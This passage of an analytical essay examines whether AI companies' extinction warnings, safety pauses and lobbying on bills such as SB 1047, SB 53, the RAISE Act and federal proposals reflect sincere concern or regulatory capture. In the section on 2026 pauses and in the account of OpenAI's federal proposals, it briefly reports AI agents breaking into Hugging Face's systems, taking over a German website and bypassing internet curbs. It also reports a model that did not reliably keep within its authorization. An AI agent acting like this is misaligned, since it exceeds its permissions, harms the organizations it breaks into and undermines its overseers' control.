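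A prospectus is also an unlikely place for advertising, because companies list every risk they can think of, knowing that investors may sue over one they left out. Anthropic's list ran to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600, but the second longest in the comparison by Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, was the 50,400-word list from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists were common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company wrote little about the risks to people other than investors.

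Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of extinction seriously, thought the prospectus played it down. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If Amodei believed that fear made Anthropic more valuable, he would have had good reason to emphasize the danger when asking for $81.3 billion.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

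Alexander also listed distraction as a motive. An essay in Flux asked why Dr Frankenstein was "holding the pitchfork", and suggested that AI's builders sacrifice far less by pointing to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with present harms. This would distract the public only if hearing about extinction made people worry less about other things.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described present problems such as bias and misinformation, or described AI's benefits. Participants then rated how worried they were about various dangers.

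The headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms. Every group was considerably more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. The two researchers were not trying to defend the doomsayers. Hoes called the catastrophic scenarios "sci-fi doom" in a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion by looking at campaign messages. They argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public action, and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to pay more attention to AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work.

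The experiments measured what people felt just after reading a few headlines. They could not measure the effect of several years of such headlines, which every participant had already lived through. They also do not test Kayser-Bril's claim, which was about officials in Brussels. A voter can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends a day on extinction has one less day to discuss discrimination. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" draw attention away from present ones. Researchers could test whether it does among lawmakers by counting the hearings, amendments and officials devoted to each kind of harm before and after the warnings of 2023.

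### What did caution cost in 2026?

The Flux essay assumed that warnings cost AI companies very little. In 2026 some of them gave up more than that:

- OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August.
- In September it stopped most other work with its most capable models whenever they could use outside tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.
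- It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorized to do in internal tests. Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's account in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.
- Anthropic stopped some outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks, by its own account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

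Neither company has published what this cost. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter, but a pause in training does not stop sales of existing models. A pause costs the company money later, if a competitor releases a better model first. Shelving a finished product is more expensive, because the company has already paid to develop it.

All of these decisions have less flattering explanations. OpenAI acted after its agents had broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic acted after its models had done something similar during tests. The commercial reasons Sacks gave for slowing down would probably have been enough to make either company pause.

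The pauses are weak evidence that executives fear extinction, but better evidence that the companies' warnings are more than talk, because the problems were serious enough to interrupt valuable work. If OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for publicity, it would probably have announced the decision prominently itself. Instead, the news came out through a newspaper, though companies sometimes brief reporters on purpose.

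Amodei's latest promise is harder to assess. On the day the shares began trading, he said Anthropic would pace its training and releases for "as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But according to Mowshowitz, the prospectus makes clear that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The promise also doesn't specify how much confidence is enough, so it would be difficult to show that Anthropic had broken it.

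Employees can bear a more personal cost, as Coxon probably did by giving up his equity. But a researcher with his experience can easily find well-paid work, and a public resignation can bring speaking invitations and donors. Colleagues who knew as much as he did stayed. Other employees signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which took some courage if their managers disagreed with it, but much less once Amodei and Altman had publicly supported slowing down.

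### Who has nothing to sell?

Many people who warn about AI do not work for a company that sells it. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google so that he could speak freely. He invested in Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, but alarm about AI is more likely to hurt that investment than help it. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, runs a nonprofit laboratory called LawZero. It has no frontier product, but its first donors included Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, so Bengio depends partly on people who share his concern.

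Several of the best-known people who reassure the public about AI have a financial interest in it. Andreessen and Ng invest in AI start-ups, and Huang sells the chips. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has long rejected their fears, spent more than a decade at Meta before leaving to start his own AI company. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, are among the exceptions. They argue that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies, and neither has a model to sell.

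Profit is as good a reason to discount reassurance about AI as it is to discount warnings. Ignoring everyone with a financial interest would exclude Amodei and Altman, but also Andreessen, Huang and LeCun, and the academics left on both sides would still disagree.

| Party | What it sells | What alarm brings it | What alarm costs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Access to their models | Publicity, recruits and a hearing with lawmakers | Stricter rules, lawsuits and delayed products |
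| Open-weight developers | Often something else, such as Meta's advertising | Support, if people fear control by a few closed companies | Rules they can't follow once people have downloaded a model |
| Chip makers | Processors | Very little | Slower building of data centres, and export controls |
| Venture investors | Stakes in young companies | Gains on frontier developers, if rules hold back their rivals | Losses on start-ups that can't afford the rules |
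| Safety organisations and their funders | Research and advice, mostly paid for by donors | Donations, jobs and influence | Lower value for any Anthropic shares they hold or hope to receive |
| Academics | Research, books and talks | Grants and readers for those who study the danger | Less attention for those who study other harms |
| The press | News | Readers | Credibility, if the alarm proves false |

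## What have AI companies asked lawmakers for?

Frontier developers could benefit from rules that keep rivals out, but other rules could hurt them by delaying their own products, so their interests alone aren't enough to show which rules they want. Their letters to lawmakers and the amendments they requested are better evidence, and these have often differed from what the companies said in public.

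### A licence in Washington, a lighter law in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away from a company that broke its safety standards. Ng feared this kind of rule, which resembles the occupational licences that Stigler studied. OpenAI had the most capable model on the market, so it could probably have met the standards sooner than a newcomer.

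Altman also told the senators that new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers. A week later OpenAI's leaders wrote that models below a high threshold of capability should need neither licences nor audits. That threshold would have exempted most start-ups, but not the few trying to catch up with OpenAI. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included a licensing body, but Congress did not enact it.

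In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act, based on documents he got from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In a paper it sent officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The high-risk label would have brought duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not apply the label to all general-purpose models. It gave the makers of "foundation models" separate duties, a late addition that OpenAI told Time it had supported.

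Critics often cite the two episodes together as proof of hypocrisy, but OpenAI may simply have changed its mind, since it wrote its paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman spoke to the Senate. The requests also covered different systems. Altman wanted a licence mainly for more powerful models that nobody had built yet, while the paper was about products OpenAI was already selling. A company can consistently hold both positions, but doing so is also convenient, which is close to Kayser-Bril's complaint. About a week after Altman asked the Senate for regulation, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

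### California's SB 1047

In 2024, the companies had to take a position on SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and keep a way to shut them down. The state could have sued a developer that did not take reasonable care to prevent a disaster.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should handle national security risks. But the three Senate bills OpenAI had endorsed in July would have required much less of the company. None would have required a licence, and one would have given a legal basis to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models by agreement with their developers.

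Meta argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be held responsible for what other people did with them. That objection suited Meta's business, but it was also reasonable, because nobody can take back an open model once it is released. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, even though it would have covered his own company, xAI.

Anthropic took a position in between, saying in July that it would support the bill only if lawmakers amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency and to stop California's attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. The legislature made both changes, at least in large part. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it covered only large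 and expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

The drafts show that Anthropic helped weaken the bill. In its defence, Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough to write detailed safety rules, and that companies would find the best precautions themselves if they had to pay for disasters. Economists make the same argument for relying on liability in other industries. The argument works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth.

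The episode is also evidence against the claim that AI companies seek regulation to keep out competitors. A company with that aim should have welcomed a new agency with detailed rules, but Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove the agency. If SB 1047 would have protected OpenAI, Google and Meta from smaller rivals, they evidently thought the protection did not justify the bill's burdens.

### 2025: whose job is it to regulate?

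Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and promised to speed up American AI. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported in March that leading AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China. That month OpenAI asked the administration to protect companies from hundreds of proposed state laws in return for the companies' voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

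In May Altman testified to the Senate again, and Ted Cruz asked him how much harm it would do if America copied Europe and made companies go through a heavy-handed approval process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. Cruz's question was leading, and Altman may have favoured a lighter kind of approval. But Altman had himself proposed a licensing agency two years earlier, and he did not defend the idea in his answer.

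House Republicans then passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Amodei publicly opposed the ban. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he wanted a federal law requiring developers to publish their safety practices, and accepted that it could replace state rules once Congress passed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

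Meanwhile Wiener had written a narrower bill, SB 53, which mostly required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both. The change would have spared OpenAI some duplicated paperwork, but it would also have let commitments the company had already made replace duties that California could enforce.

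OpenAI now lists SB 53 among the laws it "has supported" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). But the company originally opposed the law and later pushed to toughen it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that it was too broad and that large fines for minor violations could hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, replied that it did not apply to small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53 and signed it in December. OpenAI and Anthropic then both spoke in favour of it, though by that point they had very little to lose by supporting it.

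Trump tried again that month to stop state regulation, this time without Congress. He signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and look for ways to withhold money from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors and lawmakers from both parties objected. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the Justice Department set up a task force to sue states, but that several other parts of the plan had stalled by the following May.

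### 2026: OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

In May 2026 Lehane gave Axios an interview about the relationship between AI companies and the government. Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) summarized the companies' needs, in the reporters' words rather than his, as "light regs, contracts". Three weeks later OpenAI published a fuller proposal for a federal law. OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism": states would pass similar laws, and Congress would then turn them into a national standard (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

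The next day, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, an Illinois law on audits of frontier developers. The company wanted Congress to require a federal office to evaluate the most capable models. It also wanted a comprehensive federal law, once in place, to override state laws on the same risks.

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 9 September Lehane publicly called for mandatory national rules and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned in December. OpenAI wanted common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. It also wanted a law requiring developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what people intended. Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands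 more than voluntary commitments".

Under one of his proposals, a company whose model broke through another organization's security without permission and got into its protected systems would have to notify the victim promptly in writing. OpenAI was asking for a rule that its own conduct a few weeks earlier might have broken. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report from the same day, mentions that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website that spring, and that company officials had known about it for weeks without making it public.

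Lehane also endorsed four California bills. SB 813 created a process for approving independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 set standards for AI auditors. The other two covered chatbots used by children and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills in the past. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had lobbied against some of them.

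All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's endorsement can't have won over any legislators. It probably made little difference to Newsom either, since he signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters, or the day before, according to Stanciuc. The endorsement still has some value because it makes it harder for OpenAI to attack the laws later.

On 29 September, OpenAI joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had rejected voluntary commitments as insufficient. The Associated Press reported the accord as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. A company can sincerely sign a pledge while asking for a law, and few would want to be the only one to refuse the President. But the accord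 gave lawmakers who did not want to regulate AI a reason to wait, much as the comic book publishers' Comics Code once did.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic called on Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) says that states should "retain full authority to legislate" if there is no strong federal law. It says that federal law should replace state law only on a few specific subjects, such as evaluating models, and that complying with federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

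On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check every six months that they were following them, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains. In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

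Anthropic privately gave a few congressional offices its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models, publish the results and submit to outside evaluation. The government could have blocked a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could have suspended a model, and it would first have had to persuade a federal judge, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

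Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act and found it much weaker in several places:

- Evaluators would have needed no licence and could have certified themselves. Developers would have chosen and paid them, so evaluators could have competed to be the least troublesome.
- The judge would have had to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. The draft did not mention the harm that might come from leaving the model in use.
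- State courts and legislatures could not have suspended a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so any stricter rule would have needed another act of Congress.

Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on models that escape containment. The draft would also have let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which earlier proposals had mostly ignored. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had offered, though he too thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

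Anthropic had a particular reason to want limits on the government, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A rule allowing only one department to act, and only with a judge's approval, would have protected it from a repeat. It would also protect every other developer, including reckless ones. People can reasonably want a judge to restrain a government that punishes companies it dislikes, but that is not a reason to let evaluators certify themselves.

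Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics a few days later. He promised to revise the parts on state law and said the company was looking for ways to stop developers from shopping around for lenient evaluators. He also pointed out that the threshold for harm came from California law. Mowshowitz printed the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, where he argued that a bill circulated by a company is an opening offer, and that this one started out weaker than a bill already in Congress.

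### Is one national rule more regulation or less?

Nearly all these companies say they want a single national standard. Whether that means more regulation depends on what the standard requires and which state laws it replaces.

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. For example, California's SB 53 normally gives a developer 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives it 72 hours. If Congress set a seven-day deadline, it would look like an increase in regulation, because California's deadline is longer and many states have none. But if the federal rule were a ceiling, a company that operates in New York would have four more days to report than it has now. A floor would leave the company's 72-hour deadline in place and also require it to report to the federal government.

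The same reasoning applies to most rules on how companies build a model. Companies usually sell the same model in every state, so the strictest large state effectively sets the standard for the whole country. A federal ceiling less strict than that state's rule weakens regulation, even if it is stricter than the average state's rule.

A federal ceiling also prevents stricter state laws in the future, which matters a great deal when a technology changes quickly. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Its freeze on state laws would at least have ended after three years.

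Companies have a fair case against having to follow different laws in each state. Filing the same report in several formats costs money without making anyone safer, and small developers can least afford it. A federal agency can also handle classified information about weapons, which a state auditor usually can't. Cimino added that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI law that does not limit regulation by either the states or the federal government. If he is right, including such a limit could help win their votes.

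The ten-year ban proposed in 2025 was plainly a request for less regulation, because it would have removed state rules without replacing them. OpenAI's 2026 position is harder to classify. Lehane wrote that harmonizing state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place", but OpenAI's June agenda had supported overriding state laws on frontier safety once Congress had acted. OpenAI's proposal would increase regulation if the federal law were at least as strict as the strictest state law and a federal agency could tighten it later. Anthropic's framework roughly met those conditions in June, but the bill Anthropic circulated did not.

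Congress may now choose a floor, meaning a federal minimum that states can exceed. Democrats won both houses in November, and Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only state laws that are less strict, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. A floor would remove most of what a company could gain by using federal law to avoid stricter state laws, so a company that supported one would be more credible when it said it wanted more regulation.

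### Money in the midterms

Companies and their executives also tried to influence who would write the laws. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light federal rules, began in August 2025 with money from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action and its allied committees backed candidates who wanted stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million Public First Action had raised by the time of the report. Ordinary lobbying budgets are far smaller. OpenAI, for example, reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before.

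| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known backers | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The last two rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before officials had called two of the races involving Leading the Future. That group's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. It spent about $1.1 million per candidate, and Public First spent about $3.7 million.

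Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Since the side that spent more lost, the result doesn't show that money decided the race, but other lawmakers may still have taken it as a warning of what to expect if they wrote a similar law.

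That same month, OpenAI had listed the RAISE Act among the laws it supported. Its president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million of his own money to the network that was trying to defeat the Act's author. A company need not share its executives' politics, but lawmakers were likely to notice the donation as well as the policy statement. After many OpenAI employees objected, Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million.

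Leading the Future had less success in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, after the network and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million to help her. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but backed state AI rules that the network's donors opposed. Mowshowitz notes that Meta had put $65 million into politics and took back $25 million before the election.

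Wiener won a seat in the House with help from Public First, as did Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, so candidates who favoured regulation may have won because voters agreed with them. It is easier to block a law than to pass one. A bill has to get through both houses of Congress and past the President, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. Money spent on blocking or weakening rules therefore achieves more than money spent on getting a rule passed, whatever the reason for wanting the rule.

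### What the positions fit

Under entry-barrier capture, a large company would ask for expensive duties and resist exemptions for small rivals. Under weakening capture, it would try to remove duties, delay them or make them voluntary. A sincerely worried company should accept duties that burden it, preferably before anyone forces it to. The last column of the table lists the motives that each position fits, though this fit doesn't prove the motive.

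| Company | Bill or proposal | Position | What it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU AI Act, 2022 | Argued that its general-purpose models were not high-risk | Weakening capture |
| OpenAI | Federal licence, 2023 | Proposed it | Entry-barrier capture or sincere concern |
| OpenAI, Google | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Weakening capture, or a sincere preference for federal rules |
| Meta | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Weakening capture, or sincere concern for open models |
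| Anthropic | SB 1047, 2024 | Asked for a narrower bill, then gave qualified support | Weakening capture or sincere concern |
| Anthropic | Ten-year ban on state laws, 2025 | Opposed | Sincere concern, or a wish for rules that bind its rivals |
| OpenAI | SB 53, 2025 | Asked California to accept other commitments instead | Weakening capture, or a wish to avoid duplication |
| Anthropic | SB 53, 2025 | Endorsed before it became law | Sincere concern, or low cost to a company that already published safety plans |
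| Anthropic | RAISE Act, 2025 | Criticized the bill, then supported the signed law | Weakening capture or sincere concern |
| OpenAI | RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Supported in its 2026 agenda | Sincere concern, or a step towards one national rule |
| OpenAI | SB 813 and AB 1405, 2026 | Endorsed after the legislature had passed them | Sincere concern, or a wish for better publicity |
| OpenAI | Mandatory federal rules, 2026 | Called for them | More than one |
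| Anthropic | Its own draft federal bill, 2026 | Circulated it privately | Weakening capture, with some sincere concern |
| All six signatories | White House accord, 2026 | Signed | Weakening capture, if it takes the place of a law |

Only Altman's licensing proposal closely fits the charge that Andreessen and Ng made in 2023. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly asked lawmakers to exempt small developers. Lehane wrote that safety rules should apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and should not become a way to restrict open models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's framework likewise covers only the largest developers. These exemptions don't help a company that is about to outgrow them, but a developer that mainly wanted to burden start-ups would be unlikely to keep asking lawmakers to exempt small developers.

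Capture that weakens rules fits more of the record, as Carpenter and Moss would expect. It fits least well where a company supported a binding rule early. Anthropic backed SB 53 while Newsom could still have vetoed it, as he had vetoed SB 1047, and opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation when the White House wanted it. Opposing the ban probably hurt the company more, since it annoyed an administration that later punished Anthropic, though for several reasons that are hard to separate.

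As with DuPont's decision to give up CFCs, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI called for mandatory rules out of concern about the danger or out of self-interest. The Hugging Face break-in was new evidence of danger, but it also made a strict law more likely, so either motive would have given the company reason to change its position that summer.

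## Is there evidence that AI rules have been captured?

A company can ask lawmakers for a convenient rule and not get it. Even if it gets the rule, showing capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard requires evidence that its lobbying plausibly caused the result and that the result left the public worse off. Researchers have interviewed policy experts, coded news stories, counted the sources in letters to regulators and analysed how companies talk about safety. These studies provide useful evidence about influence, but they don't prove that any particular AI law was captured.

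### Too much regulation or too little?

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. Most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, but many were worried about how much influence the industry already had. Most feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none.

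Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, which is the charge Andreessen and Ng made. Two of the three doubted it. One said that AI developers had not yet turned their technology into successful products, so they had little to protect. That was a fair point in early 2024, but Anthropic now takes in billions of dollars a month. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run could cost a billion dollars. This argument has held up better, since a company that can raise a billion dollars can probably afford to comply with regulations.

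A former congressional staffer described a subtler way for a large company to gain, which is to ask lawmakers to write its existing practices into law. The company would then have nothing new to pay for, while its competitors would have to spend money to catch up.

These are the opinions of a small group, recruited partly through referrals, that included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, and preventing harm was the only one that most of them shared. If experts can't agree on what the public interest requires, it is hard to show that a policy has departed from it.

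In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, bribery and hyping the technology, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Reuters published 75 of the articles around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. The other 25 came from a private forum where researchers shared news stories.

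The figure of 249 doesn't measure how much capture there was. One of the mechanisms is disregarding existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, which may be illegal but need not change any rule. Two people read each of the 100 articles. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled their differences by discussion. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the forum but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues don't claim that any of the mechanisms caused a particular policy.

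In 49 of the articles, they found arguments that they thought served to excuse capture. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest, such as the fear of losing an AI race. The recurring arguments they describe do not include fear of catastrophe.

That absence counts against the claim that companies use talk of extinction to escape regulation. The first group of Reuters articles covered the months of the Bletchley Park summit in England, which was largely about catastrophic risks, and of the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. If the tactic was common, it should have shown up there. But the team describes only arguments against regulation or for lighter regulation. Researchers who mainly expected companies to obstruct rules could have overlooked an executive who used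 fear to ask for them.

### How companies influence the rules

Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees which methods of influence mattered most. They named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and remedies lawmakers consider, most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They named direct advocacy in 13 and influence through academic research in 10. The interviewer had shown them a list of methods beforehand, which probably made some answers more likely.

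Interviewees gave several examples of agenda-setting. Companies told officials that regulation would help China win an arms race, or that lawmakers had to choose between safety and innovation. Companies also preferred to argue about technical details, where they knew far more than anyone in government. They published their own safety policies, such as the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic promises stronger precautions as models become more capable. An executive at a think tank worried that these policies were setting the agenda for regulation.

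Yew and Judge (2025) develop that worry in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They point out that companies say their tests of dangerous capabilities are rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, so the public can trust promises that depend on those tests. The companies also say that the science behind the tests is still "nascent", so it is too early for detailed laws. OpenAI used that word in a 2023 submission to the US government, and Amodei used it in a 2024 letter about SB 1047.

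Both statements can be partly true, since a test may detect one danger well and miss another. But a company that uses its tests to reassure the public has a weaker case for arguing that they are too immature to put into law. Yew and Judge also compare paid evaluators with the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, which had a reason to give good ratings because the banks they rated paid them.

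Their paper analyses arguments and examples but doesn't measure anything. It doesn't show that any government gave up a binding rule because companies had run safety tests, and the two researchers accept that the techniques may protect people.

California's SB 53 is a partial test of both views. Several large developers had already published safety policies voluntarily, and the law made it compulsory to publish one and follow it. The voluntary policies did set the agenda, as the think-tank executive expected, but they became the basis of a binding law instead of a substitute for one. SB 53 also fits the former staffer's theory, because a law modelled on what the leading companies already do will cost them very little.

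Agenda-setting is hard to observe, but comments sent to regulators are public. Before an American agency issues a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider comments from anyone who sends them. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which large companies overwhelm officials with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was happening with AI. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. They removed short comments, mass mailings and unreadable files, then used language models to find the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

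In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and more legal sources. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture.

But they counted sources, not influence. A company that cites nothing might still impress an official by describing its own unpublished tests, or it might make its case in private. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Comments may not matter much in any case. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

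### Are safety rules especially easy to capture?

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI & Society* in 2025 that AI safety rules are especially open to capture. There are good reasons to take this seriously. Dickinson cites the law professor Gary Marchant, who says that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and money to regulate new technologies fully, which is one reason they turn to the industry for guidance. AI companies also control much of the information about their models. For example, interviewees told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

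"Safe" is also harder to define than, say, a maximum price. Somebody has to decide which tests a model must pass and who is qualified to run them, and each decision gives companies a chance to influence the outcome. A post on the forum LessWrong, *reverse regulatory capture*, adds that broad standards leave officials more discretion than precise rules do, and so more room for informal influence. But precise rules for AI go out of date quickly.

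The usual reply is that people also use the charge of capture to block regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of accusations that serve the accuser's interests, and they list Andreessen's essay among their examples. They also warn that it can be premature to call a policy captured while lawmakers are still debating it. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during the Bletchley summit, similarly argued that not every safety rule was capture, and that even some challengers to the biggest companies wanted the government to step in.

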